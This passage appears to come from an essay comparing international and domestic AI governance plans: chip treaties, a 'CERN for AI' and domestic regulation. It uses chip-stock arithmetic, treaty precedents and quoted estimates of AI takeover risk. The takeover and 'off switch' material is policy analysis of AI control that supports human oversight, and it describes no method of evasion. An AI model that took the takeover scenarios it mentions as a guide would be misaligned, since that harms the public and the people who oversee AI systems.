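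Ngo's approach looks best if AI improves gradually. He notes that AI's effects on the world have lagged far behind its test scores, and expects control over AI to become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military in 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replies that companies already use AI to speed up AI research, and that this is probably AI's most important effect. Recent evidence favours Kokotajlo on this point, and faster AI research leaves less time for domestic politics to work.

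### Treaties that limit chips

A chip treaty would resemble older arms reduction agreements. Larsen suggests that countries could limit either the number of AI chips they hold or the number they acquire each year. The compute-capped version of Plan A would keep the Consortium and its rules on research, but a pure chip treaty would have neither, so governments wouldn't need to agree on which algorithms are dangerous or to publish their companies' methods.

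The two kinds of limit work quite differently. If a fifth of all chips fail each year, then

chips next year = 0.8 × chips this year + new chips

Making 40 million H100-equivalents a year would hold the stock at the 200 million expected in early 2029. Freezing production at 100 million a year would let the stock keep rising towards 500 million. If production stopped altogether, about 21 million would remain after ten years. By Larsen's rule, that roughly tenfold cut would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of about six, but ten years of software improvements could easily offset the slowdown. In the strictest version, countries would also retire the machines that print advanced chips, which would make a restart much slower but raise the price of every computer.

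Dividing the chips would be the hardest part. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Many Japanese officers resented the smaller share, all three navies turned to building cruisers that the treaty hardly restricted, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A freeze on AI chips would lock in China's tenfold disadvantage, so a scenario would need to explain why China accepts that ratio or why the United States gives up its advantage. It would also need to explain which chips the freeze would hardly restrict, since countries could build those instead.

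Some people would also object to the tracking, which Astral Codex Ten reports was one of the most common complaints about Plan A. Critics called it an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". A chip treaty needs a register of chips but may not need to record what each one does, so it should be somewhat less intrusive. That advantage would disappear if software improved so much that even the permitted chips became dangerous.

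### A single international project

Larsen's "CERN for AI" is named after the European laboratory where countries share particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. Under this plan, one international project would develop frontier AI, and regulators would keep every other project well behind. This would remove the race between companies and leave governments with only one set of frontier weights to guard.

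Most existing proposals with this name are much milder. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends that Europe create a jointly governed institution with frontier-scale compute. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, proposes that "bridge powers" outside the American and Chinese camps build reliable AI together, with CERN and Airbus as models. The aim is to preserve their sovereignty and give them more say in global AI governance. Such a project would add another competitor unless somebody also restrained the American and Chinese companies. Larsen's plan would require those companies to stop developing new models.

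The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent, and the commenter on Larsen's post mentions a group that wants a version of it for AI. The United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but would have kept its own bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. An AI project would face the same argument over whether American companies should hand over their best models before or after inspectors confirm that China has no secret ones.

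Whoever ran the project would also control the only frontier AI. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* describes the opposite arrangement, in which transparency produces many suppliers in many countries, as in the car industry, and each country keeps its own regulator. A single project would need extremely good safeguards to be as hard to capture as that arrangement. CERN offers little guidance on such safeguards because its discoveries don't help anyone seize power and it never asked physicists elsewhere to close their laboratories.

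*Early US policy priorities for AGI* (AI Futures Project, 2025) complains that people debate institutions such as a CERN for AI without much discussion of how they would come about. A scenario would have to specify which country hosts the computers, what votes are needed to start a training run, and what happens if a member leaves with a copy of the weights. It would also have to specify who may use the finished model. If the project sells access widely, competitors can train on the model's answers and catch up, but if it doesn't, most people will get little from the AI their governments paid for.

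### The plans side by side

| Plan | What it mainly restricts | What makes it attractive | Hardest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Training runs, dangerous research and new compute | Years of work on alignment with capable AIs | Keeping a complicated deal together until 2040 |
| Plan S | All frontier progress | A simple rule | Agreeing when to restart |
| Domestic regulation first | American companies, then others | It can start without China | Slowing down while China may not |
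| Chip treaty | The stock or production of chips | No need to judge research | Dividing the chips, and keeping up with better software |
| CERN for AI | Every frontier project but one | No race between developers | Deciding who controls the project |

The plans also overlap more than the table suggests. All except the first stage of domestic regulation need inspectors who can find chips, so a country could pay for that work before choosing a plan. MIRI similarly proposes building an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, before any halt begins.

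### Worse plans that are easier to adopt

Larsen would also like scenarios for plans that he considers less desirable than Plan A but that governments might find easier to carry out. Judging by some of the team's figures, these could be worth the effort. In the August example, domestic regulation cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to 40 per cent. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent. If the two risks are treated as comparable, which is only roughly right, Plan A reduces the risk by 60 points, compared with 35 for domestic regulation.

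| Chance that governments adopt Plan A | Expected gain from Plan A | Chance of adoption at which domestic regulation does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 9% |
| 10% | 6 points | 17% |
| 20% | 12 points | 34% |

A 17 per cent chance of serious domestic regulation seems plausible, with Democrats about to control Congress and several chief executives asking for rules, although a presidential veto could stop it. The first plan could also lead to the second. Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps includes a rule that companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. Somebody could write a short scenario about that rule without inventing a treaty.

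Nobody seems to have published a rival close to Plan A's length since July. The reviewer who wrote *Plan A by AI 2040* had already analysed, in much less detail, a broadly similar pause as what fairly competent governments would do. Fans have made a visual novel, but it retells Plan A. The AI Futures Project has published proposals, forecasts and Senate testimony since July, but no second scenario.

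The work is more urgent because of one of those forecasts, an update the AI Futures Project published on 10 November titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, any plan that waits for the president who takes office in 2029 will start too late. The team says even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, and a page that begins with the new Congress in January 2027 would be a useful start.
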